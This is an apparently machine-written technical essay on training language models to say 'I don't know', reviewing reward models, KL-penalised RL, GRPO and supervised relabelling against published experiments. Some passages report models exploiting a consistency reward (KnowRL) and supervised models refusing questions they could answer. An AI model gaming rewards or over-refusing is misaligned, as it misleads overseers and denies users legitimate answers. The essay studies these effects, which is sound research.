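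Now suppose labellers miss some errors. When they miss one, they treat the wrong answer as correct and prefer it to "I don't know" 90% of the time. The threshold drops quickly:

| Wrong answers that labellers catch | How often they prefer "I don't know" to a wrong answer | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 0.50 |
| 81% | 75% | 0.33 |
| 63% | 60% | 0.16 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |

In the third row, the score gap between "I don't know" and a wrong answer is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. The threshold is therefore 0.4/(2.2 + 0.4), or about 0.16, so the model should answer even when it has a five-in-six chance of being wrong. Labellers who catch fewer than half the errors would train it never to abstain.

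The example generously assumes that the reward model can distinguish a correct date from a false one. If the reward model has never learned when the Harrowmere school opened, it can only score a confident date according to how labellers usually rate confident dates for obscure schools. Any caution the policy learned from those scores would depend more on what the reward model treats as obscure than on what the policy has learned about the school.

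### Supervised labels can carry the same information

The main objection to this argument is that teaching a model to say "I don't know" doesn't require reinforcement learning. Developers can match the demonstrations to what the model recalls by writing "I don't know" as the answer to the questions it gets wrong.

Gekhman and colleagues took the training set in which half the facts were unknown to the model and replaced the answers to that half with "I don't know". At the early stopping point, the model answered 58.7% of the test questions instead of all of them, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 43.0% to 61.8%. Over the whole test, correct answers fell from 43% to 36% of questions, but wrong answers fell from 57% to 22%. With rewards of 2 for a correct answer, −3 for a wrong one and 0 for "I don't know", the average score would rise from −0.85 to about 0.05. Training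 past the early stopping point also no longer reduced accuracy on the answered questions.

Labels like these can even include the threshold. A developer could sample 30 answers to each question, as Kadavath and colleagues did, and write "I don't know" wherever fewer than 18 were right, which would build a threshold of 0.6 into the demonstrations. Kadavath and colleagues trained their own predictor on similar supervised labels.

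The objection seems right to me as far as short answers go.

 What the argument supports is feedback based on the particular model's errors, and reinforcement learning is one way of supplying it.

Defenders of reinforcement learning can reply that relabelling takes more work when answers are long. A biography may contain dozens of claims, only some of which the model knows, so no single label fits. Becker and colleagues had to break each demonstration into separate claims and have GPT-5 mini write five questions about every factual one. The base model answered each question twice, and GPT-5 mini checked the answers and rewrote the demonstration without the claims that failed. With reinforcement learning, the model writes the biography itself, so nobody has to rewrite demonstrations.

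But somebody still has to score it, and according to The Decoder, Schulman recognised that the quality of long answers is hard to measure because they usually mix true and false statements, with perhaps one error in 100 lines of code. A grader that checks every claim does much of the same work as Becker and colleagues, and a single score for the whole biography doesn't identify the claim that lowered it. Models can also now do most of the relabelling, so the reply was probably stronger in 2023 than it is today.

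A better reply may be that labels go out of date. Kaplan and colleagues' experiments show that fine-tuning changes what a model can recall, so labels made from the base model's errors may no longer fit the trained model. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, keeps sampling from the current policy. A developer could relabel periodically, but the procedure would then closely resemble rejection sampling.

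### Demonstrations for the forms, reinforcement learning for the boundaries

According to The Decoder's account of the talk, Schulman wanted demonstrations to include examples of expressing uncertainty, challenging a false premise and admitting a mistake. Reinforcement learning should then teach the model when to do each of these. Goldberg gives a practical reason for starting with demonstrations. If the model never says "I don't know", the grader cannot reward it for doing so.

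Schulman doubted, however, that the reward models OpenAI was using gave a fine enough signal to teach those boundaries. These models predicted which of two answers people would prefer, which is not an effective measure of how much better or more accurate one answer is. The gap between two Bradley–Terry scores reflects how consistently labellers prefer one answer to the other, not how much an error matters. If labellers prefer "I don't know" to a wrong school date and to a wrong drug dose 90% of the time each, both errors score 2.2 points below "I don't know". A developer would presumably want the model to be much more confident before it answers the question about the dose.

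WebGPT, an earlier OpenAI project, answered questions using a web browser. According to the TalkRL interview, a labeller could spend half an hour comparing two answers, even though training used only one bit of the result. The team also collected separate ratings of qualities such as factual accuracy, but these hardly helped. Schulman worried less about random noise than about consistent biases, such as a preference for longer answers, because a large dataset can average out noise but not bias.

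One early result also appears to conflict with the argument. A commenter on Goldberg's post pointed out that in the published evaluation of InstructGPT, the supervised model made things up less often than the versions further trained with reinforcement learning. Another commenter replied that this was true only of the largest model, and by a small margin. The evaluation used tasks such as summarising a supplied text, which don't depend on the model's own knowledge, so the result is weak evidence about abstention.

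## How often a behaviour must already occur for reinforcement learning to strengthen it

A grader can reward "I don't know" only if the model sometimes says it, which is why Goldberg wanted to start with demonstrations. Whether the model says it in one answer in ten or one in a million makes fairly little difference in the mathematics of the KL-penalised objective, but in experiments it can determine whether training works at all.

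### The exact optimum

For a single prompt, the objective is to choose the probabilities π(y) that maximise

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_y \pi(y) = 1.$$

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the solution. Add a multiplier λ for the constraint, differentiate with respect to each π(y), and set the result to zero:

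$$r(y) - \beta\left(\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$$

Since β and λ are the same for every answer, log π(y) equals log π_ref(y) + r(y)/β plus a constant. The new probability is therefore proportional to the old one times exp(r/β), which is the solution given earlier.

Suppose that every hedge scores Δ more than every other answer. If hedges start with probability p and end with probability p′, then

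$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\; e^{\Delta/\beta}.$$

If a model hedges with a probability of 2%, the odds of a hedge are 1 to 49. An advantage of 4β multiplies those odds by about 55, which raises the probability to about 53%. If the probability starts at exactly zero, it stays at zero however large the reward for hedging is.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as a Bayesian update in which the starting model is the prior and the reward is the evidence. On this reading, a behaviour with zero probability under the starting model stays at zero, however high its reward. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that the formula is the same for a learned reward model and an answer checker, because only the source of r differs. *Exponential families from a single KL identity*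 (2026) traces the formula through earlier work in statistical physics and control theory, and remarks that language-model researchers largely rediscovered it.

In this formula, the required advantage grows slowly as the behaviour gets rarer. Raising a behaviour from 2% to 50% takes an advantage of 3.9β, and raising it from one in a million to the same level takes 13.8β, three and a half times as much.

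### Where training departs from the optimum

Korbak and colleagues distinguish two ways training can go wrong. The reward may define the wrong target, or the algorithm may fail to reach the target the reward defines. The second problem is why rare behaviours are hard to strengthen.

The algorithm learns only from the answers it samples. Take the simplest possible policy, with one parameter that sets the log-odds of hedging. The average update to that parameter is proportional to

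$$p(1-p)\,\Delta.$$

When the model hedges in 2% of its responses, learning is about 13 times slower than when it hedges in 50%. When it hedges in one response in a million, learning is 250,000 times slower on average, but that average is misleading because almost every batch contains no hedges.

The formula also treats each prompt separately, but a model uses the same parameters to answer every prompt, so rewarding a hedge about Harrowmere also changes its answers about other villages. A behaviour can therefore spread to prompts on which the model never produced it, or become rarer because training made another behaviour more common.

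Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, studied the sampling problem formally. For a distribution π of good answers and a model π̂, they define

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi \,\|\, \hat\pi) = P_{y \sim \pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\hat\pi(y \mid x)} \ge N\right],$$

averaged over prompts. This is the share of good answers that the model makes at least N times too rare, so a low value is better. If an expert would give a particular hedge 10% of the time and the model gives it 0.1% of the time, the ratio is 100. The hedge counts as covered for N = 1,000 but not for N = 50.

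Chen and colleagues proved that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for Best-of-N, which draws N answers and keeps the best one, to succeed. For reinforcement learning, they write only that some form of coverage "is thought to be necessary". On a graph-reasoning task, they found that coverage could get worse while the model's overall fit to the data kept improving. A developer who picks the SFT checkpoint with the lowest loss might therefore pick one that has lost some rare behaviours.

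### Changing the starting rate on purpose

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) directly varied how often models produced a behaviour before reinforcement learning. The behaviour, quoting the box-of-chocolates line from the film *Forrest Gump* word for word, was easy to count. They fine-tuned one copy of each model to produce the line more often and trained another to avoid it until it almost never produced it. Reinforcement learning then gave a reward of 1 for an answer containing the line and 0 otherwise, with a penalty for rambling.

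| Model | Unmodified, before → after | Fine-tuned on the line, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | 3.52% → 99.9% | 28.75% → 99.6% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.48% → 10.0% | 14.04% → 98.7% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.31% → 0.71% | 7.96% → 92.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.00% → 0.00% | 42.8% → 100.0% |

All copies trained against the line stayed at 0%. The largest model did worst when unmodified and best after fine-tuning, so the starting rate mattered more than size. Clay and colleagues count Qwen3 1.7B as a failure, which seems a little harsh given its twentyfold increase. Qwen2 7B made no visible progress for its first 40 steps, so the 10% may reflect where training stopped as much as any limit on what the model could learn.

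A partial-credit reward, based on how many edits separated an answer from the line, brought Qwen3 1.7B to nearly 50%. However, the copy already fine-tuned on the line produced the exact line less often with this reward than with the all-or-nothing one, probably because near misses received almost as much reward as exact matches.

Their second task was a single competition problem, which asks how many pairs of integers from −100 to 100 satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. Qwen2.5 7B Instruct solved it in 3.9% of attempts before training. From that same starting point, training with an all-or-nothing reward raised the success rate to 10.2%, while training with a judge model that gave credit for five intermediate steps raised it to 92.2%.

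Clay and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently detailed and accurate reward can teach behaviours that the base model almost never produces. The mathematics result doesn't establish that, because the model already solved the problem about once in 25 attempts. A copy trained against the right answer until its success rate was 0% never reached the answer with either reward, though its average reward rose to about 0.6 under partial credit, so it relearned some of the steps. This failure counts less against their conclusion because training a model against the right answer is harsher than never showing it. A fairer test would give partial credit to a model that never reached the answer but hadn't been trained against it.

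### Counting successes

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, worked out how many successes a run needs in a small artificial world where they knew every starting rate exactly. They trained small language models from scratch on 9 million text games. In a typical game, a key and a hammer lie beside a locked chest. Normally the key opens the chest four times in five and the hammer does nothing. In 5% of games the lock has changed, and only the hammer works. When the key fails, the game shows the same message whether or not the lock has changed.

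After the key fails once, an ideal player would put the chance that the lock has been changed at 21%, and after it fails twice, at 57%. The hammer is the better choice when that chance is above 44%, so the ideal player tries the key twice and then switches to the hammer. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues tested nine such pairs of obstacle and tool, and varied how often the training games showed a timely switch.

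When 1 in 23 of the decisions that followed two failures in the games was a switch from the key to the hammer, 9 of 10 runs with small groups learned to switch. When the rate was 1 in 232 or lower, none of 90 runs did. Those runs also cut the base model's already small probability of using the hammer by between a quarter and a half, because the key usually worked and training kept rewarding it.

Near the boundary, most runs learned to switch tools for either all nine rules or none. Of 210 runs, 138 learned it for none, 53 for all nine, and 19 for some. In one successful run, the model never tried the hammer on one of the rules, yet its probability of switching for that rule rose by 93 percentage points. The shared parameters had evidently learned something like "if the usual tool fails, try the other one".

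GRPO compares each attempt with the average for its group, so under an all-or-nothing reward, a group in which every attempt fails produces no update. Before training, Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues calculated how many groups in a run should contain at least one attempt that switched and won, and this number was the best predictor of success. A run had an even chance of learning when about 35 such groups were expected, about a one in ten chance with 10, and about a nine in ten chance with 80. At the 1-in-232 level, where no run had succeeded, they used this number to predict that 15.1 of 20 runs would succeed with four or eight times the budget, and 15 did.

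As a rough illustration, take a behaviour that occurs in 0.1% of answers and always earns the reward. A group of 16 contains at least one instance with probability

$$1 - 0.999^{16} \approx 1.6\%,$$

so a run needs about 35/0.016, or 2,200 groups, to reach 35 successful ones. Other starting rates give:

| Starting rate | Advantage that reaches 50% at the exact optimum | Groups of 16 for 35 successes | Answers sampled |
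|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.9β | 127 | 2,000 |
| 0.1% | 6.9β | 2,200 | 35,000 |
| 0.01% | 9.2β | 21,900 | 350,000 |
| 1 in a million | 13.8β | 2.2 million | 35 million |

The second column grows with the logarithm of rarity, while the last two grow in proportion to rarity itself, so a rare behaviour can be easy to reach in theory but infeasible to reach in practice.

The table assumes that the behaviour is equally likely on every prompt. If it occurs 10% of the time on one prompt in a hundred and never on the rest, the average is still 0.1%, but several successes often fall in the same group, so the run needs about 4,300 groups. The threshold of 35 successful groups comes from models with at most 85 million parameters playing one kind of game. A KL penalty raised it by about half, and a lower learning rate doubled or tripled it. Counting successful groups is probably useful for larger models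 too, but the threshold may well be different.

### Firm decisions in place of hedges

In the same experiment, reinforcement learning left the models less well calibrated. Before reinforcement learning, they split their choices almost exactly as the ideal beliefs would suggest, choosing the hammer 22% of the time after one failure and 56% after two. Afterwards, those figures were 10% and 77%.

The reward favoured good choices, so training moved the model away from a calibrated split and towards the option more likely to win. After two failures, a player who always picks the hammer wins about 57% of the time, while one who picks it 57% of the time, to match the belief, wins only about 47%. These probabilities describe how often the model picks each option, however, and a separate reward for stated confidence could still teach a model to report its uncertainty.

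### Sharpening or composing

Researchers have disputed since 2025 whether reinforcement learning can do more than make existing solutions more frequent. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued that current methods can't. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Models trained with verifiable rewards scored higher than their base models when k was 1, but the base models overtook them when k was in the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead by about nine percentage points at k = 128.

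With so many attempts, a model may guess some answers correctly, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the correct answers on the hardest problems. Of 25 such problems that a base model had solved in one set, 24 had at least one valid chain of reasoning. They concluded that reinforcement learning makes good solutions more frequent but narrows the range of problems a model can solve. Imitating a stronger model, however, could widen that range. Their results therefore suggest that new reasoning behaviour comes from demonstrations.

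Two other 2025 papers supported the opposing view. According to Abdulsalam and colleagues, ProRL argued that prolonged reinforcement learning let a model solve some problems that the base model had failed even with extensive sampling. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught models individual string operations but withheld their combinations, then used reinforcement learning to teach the models to combine them. They report that this ability transferred to a different task if the model already had that task's basic skills. They also report that next-token training on the same data did not have these effects.

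Several controlled studies followed in 2026, and they don't all agree. In *Select and Improve* (2026), Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman trained a small Qwen model on arithmetic with disguised symbols. When the demonstrations included two-part problems, reinforcement learning extended the skill to problems with three to five parts. Without two-part problems in the demonstrations, reinforcement learning produced no improvement, even though the model had mastered the separate parts. On *OMEGA* (2025), an earlier benchmark, training on isolated skills also rarely carried over to problems that combined them.

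An experiment by Qu offers a way to reconcile these results. Qu trained three small models to perform two string operations almost perfectly, without showing them any mixture of the two. None solved any of 150 test problems in 64 attempts at each. After identical reinforcement learning, two models still solved none, and the third, Gemma 3 1B, solved 48% on the first attempt. Gemma's rare successes before reinforcement learning explain the difference. According to the training logs, it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts per problem, which could be as few as six successes in 128,000 attempts.

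A little supervised training was enough for reinforcement learning to work on one of the other models, Qwen3 1.7B. After 100 worked examples of combinations, the model solved 6% of the test problems, and reinforcement learning raised that to 45%.

Abdulsalam and colleagues also tested an existing language model, Qwen3 4B, on simplifying logic circuits within a token limit. On circuits too long for the step-by-step method, the starting model rarely succeeded even in 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solved 4 to 27 of 40 circuits at each of four difficulty levels, with 16 attempts. It had learned to merge several steps into one, and it correctly used one type of shortcut that training had never required.

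In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied reinforcement learning in chess, where the probability a model gives to every legal move can be computed. Training on easy puzzles mostly strengthened good moves that the model already preferred. Training on hard puzzles sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three, but it also reinforced wrong moves.

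Much of the dispute is about what counts as being "in" the base model. If the model produces a solution once in 100,000 attempts, a test of 1,024 attempts will miss it 99% of the time, so the solution will look new if it later becomes common. A training run that samples a few hundred thousand answers may still find it. Yue and colleagues are right that such a solution was never strictly absent, but that may not matter to a developer who could not have obtained it without training. There is good evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it already performs reliably when the combination occasionally succeeds, but little evidence that an all-or-nothing reward can teach a combination that never succeeds during training.

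For abstention, deciding when to abstain is usually a bigger problem than composition, so another experiment by Krishnamurthy and colleagues is more relevant. They taught a model two methods of solving problems, each suited to one type of problem, and had it use them at random. Reinforcement learning quickly taught it to match the method to the problem, and accuracy on harder problems rose from 47% to 96%. A model that had learned only one of the methods barely improved, from 57% to 58%. By analogy, demonstrations that mix answers and abstentions clumsily might be a good enough starting point. The analogy is imperfect because the prompt showed the type of arithmetic problem, but a prompt does not show the limits of a model's knowledge.

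A behaviour that is already common can also become more common when the reward does not favour it. Clay and colleagues trained models with random rewards on a narrow set of mathematics prompts. Qwen2.5-Math 7B improved, while an SFT version of Olmo 3 fell from 86% to about 32% on a test of school mathematics. They attribute both results to training that strengthened whatever each model already tended to do. Hedging could increase in the same way, which is another reason to include the comparison run in the clean test described earlier.

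### Partial credit from a reward model

Most of these experiments used checkers that only passed or failed an answer. A learned reward model scores every answer, so it can give different scores to answers that all fall short. This could make hedging much easier to teach when the model rarely does it.

Suppose that nearly every answer to the Harrowmere question is "The school opened in 1874", but about 2% say "around 1874". Once that wording is common, 2% of answers say "probably in the 1870s", and once *that* is common, 2% give the full hedge, with a wider range of dates and an admission of doubt. At the start, the full hedge would therefore have a probability of roughly one in 125,000. Training with a checker that rewarded only the full hedge would need over four million answers to produce 35 successful groups. With a reward model that scored each version a little above the last, training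 could reach the full hedge in three stages of about 2,000 answers each.

That depends on the scores rising at every stage. Labellers might well dislike "around 1874" more than "1874", because it is just as wrong and sounds evasive. The first step would then score below average, and training would make it and the later steps rarer. If labellers liked "around 1874" too much, the policy might stop there, much as Clay and colleagues' near misses did. Their successful judge for the mathematics problem had a known solution and five agreed milestones, whereas a reward model for hedges has only the labellers' preferences between whole answers. Korbak and colleagues stress that such a model is always a proxy for what people want.

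With graded scores, a group of sixteen confident wrong dates will rarely all receive the same score, so almost every group produces an update. If no answer in the group hedges, the update can only favour one confident answer over another, perhaps for its length or tone. GRPO usually divides by the group's standard deviation, so even trivial differences in score can have a sizeable effect. The reward can therefore rise steadily while the hedging that the run was meant to teach disappears.

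### Training on fixed pairs

Offline preference training, such as DPO on a fixed set of pairs, appears to avoid the sampling problem. If the data contain a good hedge as the chosen answer, the policy doesn't have to generate it.

But the loss doesn't require the hedge to become common. In the earlier DPO example, the formula gave the hedge an 80% chance of winning after its probability had doubled and the false date's had halved. The formula uses only the ratios to the starting model, so with the same halving, it would also give 80% if the hedge went from one in a million to two in a million. Clay and colleagues cite Ren and Sutherland (2025), who found that offline methods like DPO tend to concentrate probability on answers that were already likely.

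Online reinforcement learning also favours likely answers, as the pass@k results suggest, but its training data change with the policy, unlike a fixed set of pairs. When softened dates become common, the next batch contains more of them, including some that are softened further.

Sampling from the current model is only part of reinforcement learning's advantage. Rejection sampling can do that too, but it trains the model to imitate everything in a successful answer. Abdulsalam and colleagues found that it taught the model many invalid steps that happened to occur in successful solutions. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, compared successes with failures on the same problem, so steps that were more common in the failures became less likely. For example, an answer that hedges about Harrowmere might score well but also contain an invented headmaster. Rejection sampling would teach the model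 both the hedge and the invention, while reinforcement learning could make the invention less likely if it appeared more often in low-scoring answers.

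## Experiments on teaching models to abstain

Since 2023, researchers have trained models to say "I don't know" using supervised labels, answer checkers and learned reward models. Most of their experiments start from a chat model that already abstains sometimes, or use a prompt that gives abstaining as an option. They therefore mainly test whether training can get a model to abstain on the questions it would get wrong and answer the rest.

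### Changing only the reward for abstaining

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, trained Llama 2 7B with two reward functions. Both gave 2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one, but one gave −3 for abstaining and the other gave 0. They used trivia questions from TriviaQA and multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU, and added a fifth option for abstaining to the MMLU questions.

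By the earlier formula, the threshold for answering is 0 under the first reward and 0.6 under the second. A blind guess among four options is right a quarter of the time and earns 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 on average, which is better than the −3 for abstaining under the first reward but worse than the 0 under the second. As this predicts, when the questions became less familiar, the first model guessed more and the second abstained more. The two runs were otherwise the same, so the reward must explain the difference. But abstaining was one of the permitted answers from the start, and the grader had an answer key.

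Kang and colleagues propose that fine-tuning gives a model a default response to unfamiliar questions, which is whatever does best on average across the unfamiliar training examples. In reinforcement learning, this is the response with the highest average reward, while in supervised training it imitates the labels of those examples. When half of the unfamiliar MMLU training questions were labelled B and half C, the model's answers to unfamiliar test questions drifted towards B and C.

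Supervised "I don't know" labels worked in the same way. One model was trained with these labels on unfamiliar TriviaQA questions, and it abstained more as the test questions became less familiar. Another was trained with the same number of labels on random questions, and its abstentions didn't vary with familiarity. This second model is the random abstainer described earlier, with a Δ of about 0.

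### Supervised labels made from the model's own errors

In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) based a training method on labels of this kind, using base models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. Each model first answered every training question once. The demonstration for each question then gave the correct answer, followed by "I am sure" if the model had been right or "I am unsure" if it had been wrong.

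On three sets of unanswerable questions, such as questions with false premises, the trained models declined 87–99% of the time, compared with 1–35% for models with ordinary fine-tuning. A model that declined everything would score 100% on these sets, so these rates are weak evidence that the models decline only when they should. A better measure is average precision, which is higher when a model is more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones. On factual questions from new subject areas, the method raised the 13-billion-parameter model's average precision from 64.1 to 77.3 but lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's from 78.1 to 74.6.

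In *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024) compared supervised and reinforcement learning on labels from the same source. They sampled ten answers to each TriviaQA question from Llama 2 7B Chat, which rarely said "I don't know" unprompted, and counted a question as known only if all ten were right. For reinforcement learning, they first fine-tuned a model on half of the labelled data, so its demonstrations already included abstentions. They then trained a copy of that model as a reward model on comparisons from the other half, and ran PPO.

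The table gives the share of questions that each model answered correctly or rightly declined. Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, was not used in training.

| Method | TriviaQA | Answered correctly (TriviaQA) | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 66.9% | 37.4% | 61.5% |
| SFT | 74.8% | 28.6% | 69.9% |
| DPO | 77.9% | 39.3% | 66.5% |
| PPO | 76.5% | 35.9% | 65.2% |
| Best of 10 | 79.0% | 38.4% | 68.0% |

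SFT made the model decline too many questions. It declined 84% of the TriviaQA questions it couldn't answer correctly, but also 43% of those it could, a difference (Δ) of about 0.41. Some of these excess refusals came from the labels, which marked a question as unknown even if the model got it right nine times out of ten. After DPO or PPO, the model answered many of the questions it had wrongly declined after SFT. On Natural Questions, where the model could answer far fewer questions, SFT did better than either method, and Cheng and colleagues suggest this is because preference training encourages answering.

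The best result on TriviaQA came from sampling ten answers from the supervised model and keeping the one the reward model scored highest. This method used no reinforcement learning, so much of the benefit seems to come from the reward model's scores, however developers use them.

The same study tested whether one model's labels suit another. When Cheng and colleagues trained Llama on labels made from other models' errors, its score on TriviaQA fell from 74.8% to 69.0% with Mistral's labels and 61.9% with Baichuan's. With Baichuan's labels, it declined to answer about 81% of the questions it knew the answers to. This supports the argument that a shared set of demonstrations cannot be right for every model, although both sets also contained more "I don't know" labels than Llama's own.

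### Reward models trained on what the model knows

*Rejection Improves Reliability* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) is probably the closest direct test of whether a learned reward model can teach abstention. Its experiments also started from Llama 2 7B Chat. With a system prompt that urged caution, the model already declined 45% of arithmetic questions, but at similar rates for easy and hard ones.

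No human labelled the new comparisons. For each of 10,000 arithmetic questions, Xu and colleagues sampled several answers from the model and checked them:

- If all were correct, a correct answer beat a refusal.
- If some were correct, a correct answer beat a wrong one.
- If none were correct, a refusal beat a wrong answer.

They also used school mathematics problems from GSM8K, this time without the answer key. For these, they marked a refusal as the preferred response when fewer than half of the sampled answers agreed. They trained a reward model on general helpfulness comparisons and then on the new refusal comparisons, and ran PPO against it. They call the method reinforcement learning from knowledge feedback.

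The table restates their results as shares of all test questions:

| Method | Arithmetic: correct / wrong / declined | GSM8K: correct / wrong / declined |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious prompt only | 24% / 31% / 45% | 10% / 36% / 54% |
| PPO, helpfulness reward model | 27% / 41% / 32% | 17% / 57% / 26% |
| PPO, rule-based reward | 28% / 32% / 40% | 9% / 40% / 51% |
| PPO, knowledge feedback | 32% / 12% / 56% | 17% / 40% / 43% |
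| SFT on the preferred answers | 52% / 38% / 10% | 5% / 16% / 80% |

Ordinary preference training made the model decline less often because the helpfulness reward model it was trained against usually scored wrong answers above refusals. In GSM8K pairs where a refusal should have beaten a wrong answer, the reward model ranked the refusal higher only 27% of the time. After the reward model was trained on the new comparisons, this rose to 65%.

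On arithmetic, knowledge feedback cut wrong answers from 31% to 12% and raised the number of correct ones. The model declined addition and subtraction problems less often, and multiplication and division problems more often. The operation is visible in the problem, so the model didn't need any sense of its own knowledge to use it as a cue. Trivia questions offer weaker cues, but the method still cut wrong answers from 36% to 18% and raised correct answers from 42% to 50%.

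The rule-based reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer had surprisingly little effect. The learned reward model may have had an advantage because it drew on 10,000 more questions.

Whether reinforcement learning from knowledge feedback beat SFT depends on the scoring. Xu and colleagues use a reliability measure that gives more weight to avoiding errors when a model answers nearly everything, and to correct answers when it declines a lot. By that measure, SFT scored higher on arithmetic (61.2 to 56.5) and lower on GSM8K (20.8 to 41.5). Subtracting wrong answers from correct ones reverses both results, with reinforcement learning ahead on arithmetic (20.0 to 14.6) and SFT ahead on GSM8K (−10.8 to −23.4). The GSM8K comparison was also unequal, because only the reinforcement learning run had trained on problems of that kind.

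A reward model may give a high score to a confident answer it can't check, as in the Harrowmere example. Kang and colleagues tried to prevent this when they trained Llama 2 7B to write biographies and plot summaries. They used an automatic fact-checker that gave sample texts 2 points for each true fact and subtracted 3 for each false one, then trained reward models to predict the scores.

The standard reward model learned from texts by GPT-3.5, which had learned many facts that Llama 2 7B hadn't. The "conservative" reward model learned from texts by Llama 2 7B, its own base model. Those texts were mostly wrong on topics unfamiliar to Llama, so the reward model learned to give low scores to confident detail about such topics.

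| Share of facts that were true | SFT | PPO, standard reward model | PPO, conservative reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 47% | 53% | 64% |
| Plot summaries | 45% | 54% | 80% |

The model trained with the conservative reward wrote far fewer false facts than the SFT model and at least as many true ones. When asked about *Sam and Friends*, an old puppet show, the SFT model described a furry yellow dog and its owner. The conservative model wrote only that the show was a series of short films featuring puppets.

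This is some of the best evidence that a learned reward model can teach caution, because the demonstrations were ordinary biographies and plot summaries, which nobody had matched to Llama's knowledge. But the model learned to leave out details, which is not quite the same as saying it doesn't know. The reward models also used fact-checking that the SFT model never had.

### Three-way rewards

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct with GRPO on CRAG, a set of factual questions. The reward was 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer, so answering had a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the model was more than 50% likely to be correct. A larger Llama model judged the answers. The prompt told the models to say "I don't know" if they were uncertain, and before training, Llama did so on about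 15% of questions.

The table shows Llama's results without access to documents, averaged over CRAG and three question sets it had not trained on:

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| SFT on correct answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0.0% |
| SFT with "I don't know" labels | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
| Rejection sampling | 31.7% | 56.8% | 11.5% |
| RL, ordinary reward model | 20.7% | 57.8% | 21.5% |
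| RL, knowledge feedback | 24.9% | 34.7% | 40.4% |
| RL, correctness only | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| RL, three-way reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

The three-way reward removed more than half of the wrong answers and almost none of the correct ones. SFT with "I don't know" labels produced nearly as many abstentions, but only 37% of its remaining answers were correct, compared with 60% for the three-way reward. Xu and colleagues' knowledge feedback method again trained a reward model to favour abstention, but lost about a fifth of the correct answers.

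Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining, this time letting the model consult retrieved web pages. Rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 correspond to thresholds of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. As the reward increased, abstentions on CRAG rose from 15% to 24% to 34%, and wrong answers fell from 27% to 19% to 16%. Correct answers barely changed at first, from 58% to 57%, then dropped to 51%.

*KnowRL* (Kale and Dhami, 2025) used no answer key. The models invented tasks that they considered feasible or infeasible for themselves, then judged each one eight more times. The reward was the share of those eight judgements that agreed with the majority. After 30 rounds, Llama 3.1 8B's score on an outside test of telling answerable from unanswerable questions rose from 56.1 to 63.1, and Qwen2.5 7B's rose from 62.2 to 68.3.

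That gain is interesting because the reward depends on consistency, not accuracy. But this also means that a model that always wrongly judged a task feasible would get the full reward. The models also exploited the reward by producing very easy or very complicated tasks, and wording that made agreement more likely, until Kale and Dhami filtered such tasks out. They didn't compare the method with supervised training.

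Much of the 2026 work refines these rewards. *TIAR* (2026) adjusts the abstention reward during training and includes the three-way reward as a special case. *Abstain-R1* (2026) rewards a model for abstaining and then asking for the missing information, but its 3-billion-parameter model first learned that pattern from demonstrations.

*Knowing When to Quit* (2026) adds an "abstain" action that immediately ends the answer and earns a fixed reward. The starting model gives this action zero probability, which would make a KL penalty on it undefined, so the method applies the penalty only to ordinary tokens. Developers can thus add abstention as a new action even though it has no starting probability, but the model still has to learn when to use it.

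### When only correct answers earn a reward

Training for correctness alone reduced abstention to zero in the table above because GRPO scores each response relative to the others in its group. Abstentions score below average and become less likely if any answer in the group is correct, and if none is, they score the same as wrong answers and nothing changes. The three-way reward scores abstentions above wrong answers, so abstention can become more likely in groups with no correct answer. Wei and colleagues saw abstention rise in those groups and fall in the others.

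*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) measured this loss in four models trained on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. Every prompt invited the model to say "I don't know". Qwen2.5 7B Instruct did so on 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before training and on 8% afterwards. The other three models did so on 1% or less after training.

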